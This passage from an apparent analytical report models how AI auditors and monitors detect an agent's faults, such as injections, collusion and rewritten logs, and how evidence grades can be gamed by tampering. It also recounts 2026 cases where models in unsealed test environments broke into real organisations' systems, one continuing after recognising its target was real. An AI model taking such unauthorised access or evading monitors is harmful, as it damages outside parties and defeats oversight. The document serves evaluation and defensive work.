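The three axes, each graded from 0 to 3, give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. The grades appear here in the order control, technology, evidence, so that (1, 3, 3) is an internal team with top grades for technology and evidence. For each kind of fault:

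detection = reporting probability × catch rate × evidence gate

The reporting probability depends on the grade for control. The catch rate is the share of the agent's missed faults that the auditor finds, and it depends on the grade for technology through a number called the beta factor, β. This is the share of the agent's misses that have a cause the auditor shares, so that the auditor is certain to miss them too. The auditor also misses a few of the remaining faults through errors of its own. If agent and auditor each miss a fraction p of all faults, then:

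catch rate = 1 − β − p(1 − β)² / (1 − βp)

The model sets p at 0.10.

| Grade | Reporting probability (control) | β (technology) | Catch rate (technology) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 9.9% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 29.0% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.46 | 50.9% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 85.9% |

The evidence gate is 1 if the records are good enough to reveal the fault and 0 if they aren't. The evidence grade must be at least 1 for injections and duplicate invoices, and at least 2 for rewritten logs and collusion. The catch rates have two exceptions. Grade 3 technology includes a fixed-rule program that finds every duplicate invoice, and evidence of grade 2 or higher exposes every rewritten log.

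If the outside firm from the earlier comparison with an internal team uses another vendor's model and a tamper-evident log, it is at (2, 2, 2). The gate is then 1 for every kind of fault, so the firm's 45.8% detection rate (0.9 × 0.509 × 1) holds for injections, duplicate invoices and collusion. Its rate for a rewritten log is 90% (0.9 × 1 × 1). Mean detection over the four kinds is 56.9%, and worst-case detection is 45.8%.

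| Audit | Grades | Minimum | Injection | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Collusion | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, agent's own model, ordinary logs | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| Outside firm, agent's own model, tamper-evident log | (2, 0, 2) | 0 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% | 29.2% |
| Outside firm, another vendor's model, tamper-evident log | (2, 2, 2) | 2 | 45.8% | 45.8% | 90.0% | 45.8% | 56.9% |
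| Internal team, top grades for technology and evidence | (1, 3, 3) | 1 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% | 55.8% |
| Regulator's auditor, top grades throughout | (3, 3, 3) | 3 | 85.9% | 100% | 100% | 85.9% | 93.0% |

Only the β for grade 2 comes from measurements of AI models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge short texts, mostly by deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine were equivalent to about two independent judges. Ghanem and Al-Bander convert that result into a β of 0.46, which they say is only indicative when applied to auditing instead of judging text. The β of 0.05 is the top of the range that IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, expects for diverse programmable electronics. The other two values are assumptions.

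### How often each rule overstates

Ghanem and Al-Bander rescale each rule's score and the model's answer to run from 0 to 1 so that they can be compared. The audit graded (2, 2, 2) has worst-case detection of 45.8% out of a possible 85.9%, or 0.53 on this scale. The minimum and the average both give it two thirds of the top grade, or 0.67, which is too high. The product gives it 8 out of 27, or 0.30, which is too low.

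The rank correlations in the table measure how well each rule orders the 64 audits, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Rule | Overstates worst-case detection | Understates it | Rank correlation with worst-case detection | Rank correlation with mean detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 26.6% of combinations | 23.4% | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Average | 92.2% | 4.7% | 0.68 | 0.78 |
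| Product | 15.6% | 34.4% | 0.71 | 0.88 |

The average of the grades overstates 59 of the 64 audits, with a median overstatement of 0.33 on the rescaled range. Changing the weights hardly helps. A weighted sum with 0.5 on control, 0.3 on technology and 0.2 on evidence still overstates 90.6% of the audits. As we would expect, most of the overstatement is in the 37 audits with a zero on some axis. Their worst-case detection averages 1.3%, against 30.7% for the other 27, but an average of the grades can still give them a respectable score.

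However, the average ranks audits by their worst case about as well as the minimum does. No rule does better than 0.71, probably because all three give partial credit for an evidence grade of 1, which in the model leaves two kinds of fault completely invisible. The product's small lead might not hold in the real world, because the model itself multiplies three factors and so favors a rule that multiplies grades.

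A rule also needs to do more than avoid overstating. Ghanem and Al-Bander include a rule that gives full marks to (3, 3, 3) and zero to everything else. It never overstates, and it understates 35.9% of the time, only slightly more often than the product. But it gives the same score to an agent that audits itself and to an outside firm with excellent evidence, so it can't help choose between them.

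Their conclusion is fairly modest. Averaging overstates badly, and among the rules that distinguish between ordinary audits, the product overstates least often, while the minimum understates less than the other cautious rules. In an earlier version of the paper, they defended the minimum by how rarely it overstates. They have dropped that claim and now keep the minimum because of their argument about an adversary who attacks the weakest axis, and because it is readable. A minimum of 1 is the weakest axis's grade and refers to a level that the rubric describes, whereas a product of 6 doesn't correspond to any particular level. This readability is a real advantage, although a reader still needs the three separate grades to see which axis is weakest.

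The overstatement figures depend on treating the steps between grades as equal, which the grades don't justify. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that the average did badly under every rescaling they tried. Some of the minimum's errors don't depend on the spacing either. Of the 17 audits it overstates, nine have an evidence grade of 1 and at least 1 on the other axes. Their worst-case detection is zero, so any label that puts grade 1 above grade 0 will overstate them. Singh and colleagues say their own version gives no lower bound on reliability, and these nine audits illustrate why.

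### What a single grade hides

The minimum accounts for 77% of the variance in worst-case detection across the 64 combinations. The rest is variation between audits with the same minimum, which can be large. Among audits with a minimum of 1, worst-case detection ranges from 0% to 51.6%.

Suppose a company has an audit graded (1, 1, 1) and can raise only one axis to 3. Better evidence raises worst-case detection from zero to 17.4%. A more independent auditor or more independent technology leaves it at zero, because there is still no usable record of two kinds of fault. The minimum is 1 and the average is 1.67 in all three cases, so neither rule would help the company choose. Mean detection would rise by 5.8 points with the more independent auditor, 19.2 with the more independent technology and 19.4 with better evidence, so a company that looked only at the mean might see little reason to prefer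 evidence over technology.

Among the 1,158 pairs of audits with different minimums, the audit with the higher minimum has better worst-case detection in 70.5% of them, the same in 24.2% and worse in 5.4%. Nearly all the ties are between audits with zero worst-case detection. In 54 of the 62 pairs ranked in the wrong order, the worse audit has a minimum of 1 and the better one has a minimum of 0. For example, (3, 3, 1) has a minimum of 1 but zero worst-case detection. An internal team that uses the agent's own model but has tamper-evident logs, (1, 0, 2), has a minimum of 0 but worst-case detection of 5.9%.

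### Why fixed thresholds fail in the model

Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest provisional minimum grades for three levels of risk: (1, 1, 1) for low-risk systems, (2, 2, 2) for high-risk ones and (3, 2, 3) for safety-critical ones. Results from their own model give reason to doubt all three. An audit that just meets the low-risk minimum has worst-case detection of zero. The internal team graded (1, 3, 3) fails the high-risk minimum because of who controls it, yet its worst-case detection is 51.6%, against 45.8% for an audit that just passes. At the safety-critical level, worst-case detection is 50.9% for an audit that just passes and 77.3% for one graded (2, 3, 2), which fails on two axes.

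They blame fixed thresholds, which are applied to axes whose levels nobody has calibrated against one another. In the model, moving from level 2 to level 3 on the technology axis raises the catch rate from 50.9% to 85.9%, while the same step on the control axis raises the reporting probability only from 0.9 to 1. A fixed threshold treats the two steps alike. It also can't account for the possibility that a surplus on one axis makes up for a deficit on another.

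The specific reversals are less certain than this general point. The β of 0.05 for grade 3 describes a combination of several vendors' models and a fixed-rule program. Such a program finds only what it was written to find, so it may do nothing about injections or collusion. When Ghanem and Al-Bander keep β at 0.46 for those two kinds of fault, the (1, 3, 3) audit falls from 51.6% to 30.6%, well below the 45.8% of the audit that passes. The (2, 3, 2) audit falls to 45.8%, below the safety-critical threshold's 50.9%. Under that assumption, both thresholds put these audits in the right order.

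The result also depends on the measurement behind grade 2. If two reviewers each miss a fraction p of faults and their errors have correlation ρ, the second finds a fraction (1 − p)(1 − ρ) of the faults the first missed. Ghanem and Al-Bander start from two effective votes among nine judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Kohli reports average correlations of 0.391, 0.354 and 0.328 on three sets of texts. With Kohli's correlations and p still at 0.10, the (2, 2, 2) audit's worst-case detection is about 49%, 52% and 54%, respectively. The last two are higher than the internal team's 51.6%. These margins are too narrow to determine from the model which of the two audits a company should buy.

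Ghanem and Al-Bander call their thresholds placeholders. They want every audit to publish all three grades, with the minimum as a summary. Publishing all three doesn't fix the low-risk and high-risk thresholds, because checking each grade against (2, 2, 2) is the same as checking that the minimum is at least 2. The three grades help only if someone uses them to ask which faults the audit could have found.

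### Changing the assumptions

Ghanem and Al-Bander also varied the parameters to see which results would still hold. They varied the miss rate p between 0.02 and 0.30 and moved the four values of β up to 75% closer to their mean. Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement between two orderings, stayed between 0.606 and 0.647 for the minimum and worst-case detection. The product remained slightly better than the minimum in every setting.

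The order of individual audits was less stable. Ghanem and Al-Bander follow eight example audits, including those in the table above, and the strict order of the eight was lost whenever they compressed the values of β by half or more. Individual percentages also varied widely. The internal team with the agent's own model and ordinary logs reports 5.9% of injections in the main version, but between 2.0% and 15.7% when β for shared technology varies from 0.80 to 0.95 and the team's reporting probability from 0.4 to 0.8. Its worst case remains zero throughout because the evidence gate alone determines it.

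In another check, over 2,000 random draws, β differed between kinds of fault by up to a factor of three in either direction. The minimum then overstated in 31.1% of cases and the product in 28.5%, so the product's advantage shrank from 11 percentage points to less than three. The average still overstated in 92.0% of cases.

The check that most weakens the case for the minimum changes only how often an agent that reviews itself reports faults it missed. In the main version, it never does. If it reports 20% of the missed faults that the review catches, the average ranks audits by worst-case detection better than the minimum does, with a correlation of 0.68 against 0.58. The number of pairs of audits that the minimum puts in the wrong order rises from 62 to 134. This happens because more audits with a minimum of 0 now find something. One graded (0, 3, 2) has worst-case detection of 17.2%, while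 the nine audits with ordinary logs and a minimum of 1 still detect nothing in the worst case.

Whether self-review is worth 0% or 20% is a factual question that isn't settled by this model. But the check does show that the minimum ranks audits well when the lowest grade on an axis means that the audit fails, and less well when that grade means only that the audit is poor. The same condition applies to an Absent grade for a deployment claim.

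Taiko Toeda, a researcher in Tokyo, has replicated the calculations from the published code. This confirms the arithmetic, but the replication uses the same assumptions and so does not test them.

### The proposed fault-injection study

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose replacing the assumptions with measurements by planting faults in benchmark agents and having AI auditors look for them. The faults would be the four kinds above and fabricated records, the fifth kind described earlier. The auditors would cover all four grades of shared technology. Because the researchers would know where every fault was, they could estimate β, with a margin of error, for each kind of fault and each pair of agent and auditor, and check whether the technology grade predicts β. The plan also includes panels of three or more auditors that share the agent's technology, since data on pairs can't show whether there are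 faults that every such auditor will miss.

A smaller experiment in Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help?*, gives some idea of what the results might look like. It used 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five errors planted in each. In the main comparison, a fresh review by Opus 4.6 missed 94 of the 150 errors. A second Opus 4.6 review found 8 of those 94 (9%), and a GPT-5.4 review found 29 (31%). The catch rates in the numerical model differ in the same direction, at 9.9% for the agent's own technology and 50.9% for another vendor's.

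These figures are not a sound basis for estimating β. The first reviewer missed 63% of the errors, compared with 10% in the numerical model. Three reviews by the same AI model found 56, 37 and 29 errors, so a different choice of runs would change the shares. GPT-5.4 may also have been the better reviewer. One review by each model did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Song adds that nobody manually checked the program that matched findings to planted errors, and that the records of the same-model reviews can't be compared with raw output.

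Ghanem and Al-Bander also suggest a cheaper study that would grade the audits and tests British public bodies have already recorded in their risk workbooks. It would show how the grades relate to past decisions, but couldn't provide a value for β.

Even with good values for β, the model would leave out false alarms. It counts only missed faults, so more auditing always looks better, although somebody has to investigate every mistaken finding. An auditor could reach perfect detection by flagging every invoice. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose adding a rate of false findings next, and in their protocol they already ask auditors to report that rate beside their detection rate wherever it has been measured. The verification infrastructure provider whose register they describe has measured this rate for its own instrument. Its 2,940 evaluations included 60 clean cases, and the instrument flagged none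 of them. The evaluations did not include prompt injections or an AI auditor.

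## Chains of evidence, shared faults and tampering

The examples so far take the minimum of one list of grades from one set of tests. Engineers usually test robots and vehicles in several stages, so a claim about performance in the field also depends on how well each stage predicts the next. The grades in a list may also depend on the same clock or log, so a single fault or forgery could affect several of them.

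### From simulation to the field

Suppose the robot arm that handles glassware will work in a restaurant kitchen. Its engineers start with a pure simulation. In a software-in-the-loop test, they connect the program that will control the real arm to the simulated kitchen. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, they add the real controller board and gripper on a test rig and keep the rest of the kitchen simulated. The last stage is a supervised trial in the real kitchen.

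Each stage tests an assumption that the previous one left untested, such as how fast a real relay opens, which a simulation can't establish. But Singh and colleagues stress that later stages don't make earlier ones redundant. A field trial can't recover a software timing error that nobody logged, for example. The early stages also provide more trials. The engineers might run 100,000 grasps in simulation, 2,000 on the rig and 200 in the kitchen. A claim that the arm rarely breaks a glass, even in unusual situations, relies on the 100,000 simulated grasps, so it needs every link from the simulation to the kitchen.

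Under the minimum rule, each necessary link enters the list with its own grade. Suppose the links earn these:

- Simulation to software test: Strong. The engineers replayed the same grasps with the real control program and got the same motions.
- Software test to hardware rig: Weak. They timed a few commands on an idle controller, but never while it was processing camera images.
- Hardware rig to kitchen: Moderate. They compared the two for wine glasses and tumblers, and have no records for anything else.

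The claim is capped at Weak, even if the engineers ran each stage well. Neither another 100,000 simulated grasps nor more data from the kitchen would raise the cap. Timing the controller under a realistic load could raise it to Moderate, where the last link would become the limit.

The engineers could also bypass the weak link by repeating the 500 hardest grasps on the rig. Those results don't depend on the simulation, so their chain starts at the rig and is capped at Moderate. The claim would then cover only grasps like those 500. As with any list of supports, the minimum doesn't depend on the number of links, so a chain of ten Moderate links gives Moderate, just as a single link does.

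A containment grade may not carry over from one stage to the next. A delayed command that can only corrupt a simulated position in the software test can move a powered motor on the rig. Singh and colleagues therefore want engineers to state at each hand-off which new assumption they are testing and which controls they have added. They also want a tested way to stop the machine to be in place before real hardware joins the loop.

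### A minimum on each axis

Giving each link a single grade hides what is wrong with it. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (Kirsch, 2026), which is about computer programs rather than AI deployment, avoids this by taking the minimum separately on each of several axes. To find out whether a program can ever reach an error state, a tool may translate it into machine code, then into a logical model, and then into formulas that a solver can decide. Each translation can introduce errors.

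Each translation has a "contract" with four parts: how strong its guarantee is, whether its result is exact or allows behaviours that the original program doesn't have, which observations it preserves, and what it costs. The contract for the whole route takes the weakest value of each part. Suppose one translation is exact, but the tool has checked it only for the present run. The next is guaranteed for every program it covers, but allows extra behaviours. The route is then checked only for the present run and also allows extra behaviours, though neither translation has both weaknesses.

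The same method works for the robot arm. The table splits each link's grade by what the engineers compared.

| Link | Sensing | Contact forces | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation to software test | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Software test to hardware rig | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Hardware rig to kitchen | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
| Whole chain | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |

A claim that needs all three is still capped at Weak, because the lowest grade in the bottom row is the lowest grade in the table. But a claim about grasps so slow that a late command makes no difference doesn't need timing, so its cap is Moderate. If each link had only a single grade, the middle link would have capped this claim at Weak too.

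A chain of evidence can fail even when each link is sound. Kirsch gives a counterexample in which a program's intermediate form has two fields, g and h. One translation is guaranteed to preserve only g, but the other link relies on h. Both work as specified, and the chain still gives a wrong answer. For the arm, the comparison between the software test and the rig might cover the gripper's peak force but not how long the force lasts. If the engineers predict breakages in the kitchen from the duration, the chain fails even when both comparisons are Strong for what they cover. A reviewer therefore has to check that each link preserves what the next one uses, because the grades don't record this.

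Kirsch also shows when a chain is unnecessary. If the solver reports that an error is possible and supplies an input that causes it, anyone can confirm the error by running the original program on that input, however bad the translations were. When the solver reports that no error is possible, there is no such input to run, so the answer depends on every link. Likewise, a grasp that breaks a glass both in simulation and in the kitchen reveals a real fault even if the simulator is poor. But a safety claim based on the 100,000 grasps without a breakage depends on the whole chain, as do most claims about safe deployment.

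According to Kirsch, language models wrote all the code and most of the paper, and no human reviewed either for semantic correctness. The proof assistant Lean has checked the rules for combining contracts, so they are safer to rely on than the paper's account of how the software behaves.

### One clock behind several grades

Suppose one clock on the rig timestamps the camera images, the force readings and the commands. If it is faulty, the log may list events in the wrong order, the measured delays may be wrong, and a spike in force may appear to follow the wrong command. Observability, timing and actuator realism would all deserve lower grades, but a reviewer who doesn't know about the fault would grade all three Strong. The minimum would then be Strong, as it would be with three separate clocks.

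As the probability bounds showed, failures that coincide don't always weaken a claim that needs every support. They are dangerous when an engineer relies on one piece of evidence to catch errors in another. The log and the delay measurements come from the same faulty clock, so they will agree, and checking one against the other won't reveal the error.

Singh and colleagues leave such dependencies to the written argument, outside the minimum. One way to include the clock in the minimum is to list it as a necessary support with its own grade. If the engineers have only the manufacturer's word for its accuracy, that grade might be Weak, which would lower the cap to Weak. This works only for dependencies that someone has noticed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* provides a reasonable starting list of dependencies that supposedly redundant components may share: software, communication,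 calibration and power.

Reliability engineers call a failure of several components for one reason a common-cause failure. They measure it with the beta factor, β, the share of failures with a common cause, which the previous section used for auditors. Suppose the company runs several monitors that look for mistaken payments by its agent, and each misses a fraction p of them. In the model that Ghanem and Al-Bander adapt, the chance that all k monitors miss the same payment is:

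βp + (1 − βp) × qᵏ, where q = p(1 − β) / (1 − βp)

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and q is the chance that a monitor misses the payment because of a fault that isn't shared. The table uses p = 10% and the values of β from the auditing model, plus β = 0 for comparison.

| β | Both of two monitors miss | All of three miss | All of nine miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |
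| 0.05 | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 0.46 | 4.9% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 0.90 | 9.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |

When β is 0.46, a third monitor helps slightly and the next six make almost no difference, because the chance that all the monitors miss a mistaken payment can't fall below βp, or 4.6%. If the third monitor's misses were instead unrelated to the others', and it also missed 10% of mistaken payments, the chance that all three miss would be about 0.5%. None of this shows in the grades, because two monitors graded Strong have a minimum of Strong whatever β is.

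That 4.6% floor is less certain than the formula suggests. Toeda, who replicated the auditing model, pointed out that the same overlap between pairs of reviewers also fits a model in which some faults are harder to spot than others. Under that model, the chance that every reviewer misses a fault is 3.2% for three reviewers and 0.94% for nine, and it keeps falling as more reviewers are added. Measurements on pairs can't distinguish the two models, so Ghanem and Al-Bander now treat the floor as an upper limit.

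Removing every shared part doesn't guarantee independence either. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later theorists attributed such joint failures to inputs that are hard for everyone.

Kirsch had a similar experience with two translation routes for the same processor, one based on its written manual and the other on a formal model of it. Both routes used the same code to write their output, so a fault in that code affected both. Kirsch's software now compares the sources that each route declares and marks a route with no declared source as unknown instead of independent. The company could apply the same policy to a supplier that won't disclose which AI model its monitor uses.

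### When tampering raises the cap

Someone who wants an agent approved may falsify the evidence. Singh and colleagues write e(d) for the grade that the true evidence for dimension d warrants, and ê(d) for the grade that a reviewer infers from the falsified record. If the list of necessary dimensions stays the same, tampering creates false assurance when it raises the minimum:

min ê(d) > min e(d), with both minima taken over Rel(D)

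Falsifying a grade that isn't a bottleneck doesn't raise the cap by itself. The company's evidence for giving its agent real accounts is graded Strong for observability and reproducibility, Moderate for fidelity, Weak for attack injection and transfer, and Absent for containment. The table shows the cap and the average (on a scale from 0 to 3) if someone falsifies different grades as Strong.

| Falsified to look Strong | Cap | Average |
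|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Absent | 1.67 |
| Fidelity | Absent | 1.83 |
| Containment | Weak | 2.17 |
| Containment and attack injection | Weak | 2.50 |
| Containment, attack injection and transfer | Moderate | 2.83 |
| All four | Strong | 3.00 |

An advantage of the minimum is that a forger must deal with every dimension at the current minimum to raise the cap, whereas any forgery raises an average. The forger can also delete a record of failure, but this works only if nobody notices the gap, since missing evidence counts as Absent. The forger can also get a weak dimension removed from the list of necessary ones. The formula takes that list as fixed, so Singh and colleagues rely on a review of the claim's scope to catch the removal.

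The advantage largely disappears when one log supports several low grades. Suppose the evidence for containment, attack injection and transfer all comes from a single run log that the company's developers can edit. In one session, a developer could add false entries showing refused overpayments, blocked hostile instructions and matching results from the real sites. All three grades would rise, and the cap would go from Absent to Moderate. The number of bottlenecks is therefore a poor guide to how hard the cap is to falsify. A reviewer learns more by listing the records behind each grade and the people who can write to them. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol, the evidence grade is the lowest grade of any record the opinion relies on, so a single editable log determines it even if every other record is tamper-evident.

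An attacker can compromise test evidence without altering the log. Singh and colleagues discuss digital twins, which are virtual copies of machines, updated with live data from the real ones. If an attacker feeds false sensor data into the twin, the log may accurately record everything the twin did, and a reviewer will find no sign of alteration even though the test used false inputs. Protecting the evidence therefore means protecting the test environment and its inputs as well as the log.

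### Authentic but incomplete records

Records can also mislead when nobody has tampered with them. If trusted hardware had produced and signed the fingerprints of the 74 cut-off pages in the register described earlier, those records would have earned the top grade for evidence, even though part of each page would still have been missing.

Ghanem and Al-Bander decided not to lower the evidence grade for an incomplete record, because their grades measure only resistance to tampering. A complete log that the provider can rewrite and a truncated log that nobody can rewrite are deficient in different ways, so neither belongs above the other on a scale that combines completeness with tamper resistance. On such a scale, a grade of 2 would no longer identify the strongest adversary that the evidence can withstand, and their argument for taking the minimum depends on that meaning.

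They therefore report scope beside the grade, along with the share of important records whose scope is declared. However, an audit can still have top grades on all three axes when half its records are of unknown scope, and anyone who sees only the combined grade will miss this. The only protection is then their separate rule limiting what such records can support. Lowering the observability grade, as in Singh and colleagues' scheme, is safer for someone who needs a single cap on a deployment claim.

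Selection can have the same effect as truncation. If the company's final report leaves out the tasks its agent failed, it gives a false picture of the campaign even when every remaining record is authentic.

### Test environments that were not sealed

In July and August 2026, AI laboratories disclosed several cases in which test environments had failed to contain the models inside them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests run with a contractor, Irregular. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environment connected, and models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. For most of each run they treated these systems as part of the exercise, although one model continued after recognising that its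 target was real.

The models ran without some of the safeguards on released versions because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. Anthropic acknowledges that this is safe only if the environment is properly contained. A claim that the tests could not harm outsiders therefore depended heavily on containment, which nobody had verified. Anthropic says that measures such as validating every internet access path before testing and monitoring the logs during testing could have revealed the problem sooner.

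The minimum rule might not have stopped these tests. Under Singh and colleagues' criteria, isolation that is documented and plausible but untested is rated Moderate, although the correct rating here was Absent. A policy that called for Strong containment would have required a test of the boundary.

Reviewing the outcomes of runs would have been a poor substitute. Anthropic examined 141,006 runs and found that six were involved in the incidents. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic didn't find them until late July, when a different incident at OpenAI prompted the review.

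The failure also affected more than one laboratory. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that a misconfiguration at Irregular had given its models internet access too, and that one of them had exploited a real website. Irregular had also told OpenAI about related incidents in the same testing environment involving other laboratories. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) names Meta as a third company whose models were affected. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the internet access was unintentional.

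If each laboratory had cited its contractor's isolation as evidence of safe testing, a reader might have counted three separate assurances, even though all three relied on the same environment. The open connection may also have made the measurements less valid, because breaking into a real company's website does not measure how well a model can solve the intended exercise.

The earlier containment failure at OpenAI was different because the isolation existed and the models exploited vulnerabilities to get past it. Trying to connect to the internet from inside the environment would probably have exposed the problem at Irregular, but finding the one at OpenAI would have required testing the isolation against a capable attacker.

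Stricter isolation can also make a test less realistic. Johnson (2026), in *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, reports Irregular's view that fully testing models' cybersecurity capabilities requires internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute allowed internet access in a test that began on 25 July, so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. The institute named the networks the agents could attack but, by OpenAI's account, didn't explain how they could use the internet. It identified 19 events outside the intended scope, two involving an OpenAI model. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

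## What the conservatism costs and how to reduce it

The minimum rule can stop an unsafe deployment because of a single low grade, but it also stops safe ones whose engineers left a gap in the evidence. The remedies allow some of these safe deployments to go ahead, usually by giving up part of the rule's protection or its simplicity.

### Refusing a deployment that would have paid

Suppose the company gains b if it deploys an agent that is safe with customers' accounts, and loses h if it deploys one that isn't. If p is the chance that the agent is safe, the expected result of deploying is pb − (1 − p)h. This is positive when:

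p > h / (h + b)

If b is $200,000 a year in staff time and h is $1.8 million in refunds and lost customers, deploying pays when p is above 0.9. For an agent that only drafts replies for staff to check, b and h might be equal, and then deploying pays when p is above 0.5.

A cap of Moderate doesn't give a value for p, so it can't show which side of the threshold the agent is on. The table gives the expected results for two possible values of p. The last column assumes a perfect test, which would let the company deploy only if the agent is safe.

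| Chance that the agent is safe | Deploy now | Refuse | Run a perfect test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Gain $100,000 | 0 | Gain $190,000, less the cost of the test |
| 0.80 | Lose $200,000 | 0 | Gain $160,000, less the cost of the test |

Suppose the company refuses every agent with a cap below Strong. If 95% of agents with Moderate evidence are safe, refusing one costs the company $100,000 on average, but if only 80% are safe, refusing one saves it $200,000. The company needs to know which rate is closer to the truth to judge whether the policy is too cautious.

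A perfect test that supplied the missing evidence would be worth up to $90,000 in the first row and $160,000 in the second. Real tests are worth less, and if the agent is safe, each month of testing costs the company about $17,000 in lost benefit. Still, when the cap is low, looking for the missing evidence is usually better than abandoning the project.

The benefit b should include any harm that the deployment would prevent. If staff already make expensive mistakes with customers' payments and the agent would make fewer, refusing to deploy it leaves customers with larger losses.

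A company could try to estimate p from its own history. To show with 95% confidence that p is above 0.9 for agents with a Moderate cap, it would need 29 comparable deployments in a row without a serious loss. For 0.99 it would need 299. Few companies have such a record, and a company that always refuses these agents can't build one, so its policy could be far too strict for years without the company finding out.

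### Starting with a small deployment

A staged deployment avoids this problem by letting the company learn from real use while little is at stake. Suppose the company gives the agent 50 prepaid cards that hold $200 each and can't be topped up. The company can then lose at most $10,000 through the cards.

Whether the trial justifies a full deployment depends on the share of unsafe agents it would expose. Suppose 80 of 100 agents like this one are safe, and the trial passes all 80. If it exposes 14 of the 20 unsafe agents, 86 agents remain, of which 80 are safe. That raises p from 0.80 to 0.93, above the company's threshold of 0.9. If it exposes only 10, p rises to just 0.89, and the company should still refuse. With these figures, the trial has to expose at least 56% of unsafe agents to change the decision.

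Small trials often miss rare faults. If the agent handles 500 orders without a serious error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 0.6%. At 100,000 orders a year, that bound allows about 600 serious errors. A thief who notices the trial also has little reason to attack cards worth $200 and may wait until the agent has access to real accounts.

Singh and colleagues point out that a supervised field trial itself exposes people to direct harm and loss of privacy. Monitoring after release adds to the loss of privacy because it collects data for as long as it runs, and it is useful only if someone acts on the warnings in time. Singh and colleagues want a record of what triggered each re-evaluation and which claims the company kept or withdrew. For example, if a shop changes its checkout page, the company might suspend the claim about that shop until engineers have rerun the relevant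 tasks.

The weakest-link rule still applies to a staged deployment. The trial depends on a narrower claim, that losses cannot exceed $10,000, and the containment evidence for that claim has to be good. If someone could top up the cards, the company would be running a full deployment without knowing it.

### Work that leaves the cap unchanged

Because only the lowest grade counts, a team can do a lot of useful work without improving the claim's grade. Suppose the claim about real accounts needs fidelity, transfer and containment, which are currently graded Moderate, Weak and Absent. The engineers could do any of the following work (the costs are invented).

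| Work | Cost | Change in grade | Cap if they do only this | Average if they do only this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the copied sites | $10,000 | Fidelity: Moderate to Strong | Absent | 1.33 |
| Compare the same tasks on the copies and the real sites | $50,000 | Transfer: Weak to Moderate | Absent | 1.33 |
| Build a spending limit and try to exceed it | $30,000 | Containment: Absent to Strong | Weak | 2.00 |

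As in the earlier example, better copies raise the average (here from 1.00) but not the cap. That is usually the right signal, since the agent could still empty an account.

If the decision requires a cap of Moderate, the team needs both the spending limit and the comparison, which together cost $80,000. A team with only $60,000 can't change the decision and might reasonably do nothing. Spending $30,000 on the limit alone would make any later deployment safer, but under the rule it wouldn't count towards approval.

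Ties for the weakest rating make this worse. Singh and colleagues describe a robot policy for a workspace shared with people, tested in a large simulation and in paired comparisons with real tasks. The evidence on contact forces, timing and resistance to attack is all rated Weak. Even if the engineers validated the contact forces and timing, perhaps over many months, the cap would stay at Weak until they had also tested attacks.

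One remedy is to report progress on the full list of grades and use the cap only for the final decision. A manager can then fund the work in stages and see that two of three gaps have closed. This works only if the manager doesn't treat the number of closed gaps as a substitute for the cap, because even with two gaps closed, the robot isn't ready to work beside people until it has been tested against attacks.

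Testing the bottleneck first, another common suggestion, stops teams from improving grades that are already good, but it isn't always the cheapest order. Suppose work on the spending limit has a 20% chance of revealing a problem the company can't fix, and the comparison with the real sites has a 50% chance. Either problem would end the project. If the engineers start with the limit, which is the bottleneck, they expect to spend 30,000 + 0.8 × 50,000 = $70,000. Starting with the comparison has an expected cost of 50,000 + 0.5 × 30,000 = $65,000, because half the time they can stop there.

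When a project must pass several tests, the cheapest order starts with the test that has the lowest cost divided by its chance of ending the project. That figure is $100,000 for the comparison ($50,000 / 0.5) and $150,000 for the limit ($30,000 / 0.2), so the comparison goes first. The grades include neither the costs nor the chances, so the engineers have to estimate both.

### Mistakes in grading

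When the lowest grade sets the cap, the risk that a grading mistake lowers it can grow with the number of dimensions. Suppose a claim needs n dimensions that all deserve the same grade, and the reviewer has an independent 10% chance of marking each one a step too low. The chance that the cap is wrongly lowered is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The last column of the table adds a second reviewer who makes mistakes independently, and assumes that the two discuss every disagreement and settle on the right grade, so a mistake remains only if both make it.

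| Necessary dimensions | Cap wrongly lowered, one reviewer | Cap wrongly lowered, two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% |
| 6 | 47% | 6% |
| 15 | 79% | 14% |

Mistakes in the other direction don't accumulate. If each grade also had a 10% chance of being one step too high, the cap would be too high only if the reviewer overrated every dimension. With three dimensions, that would happen one time in a thousand.

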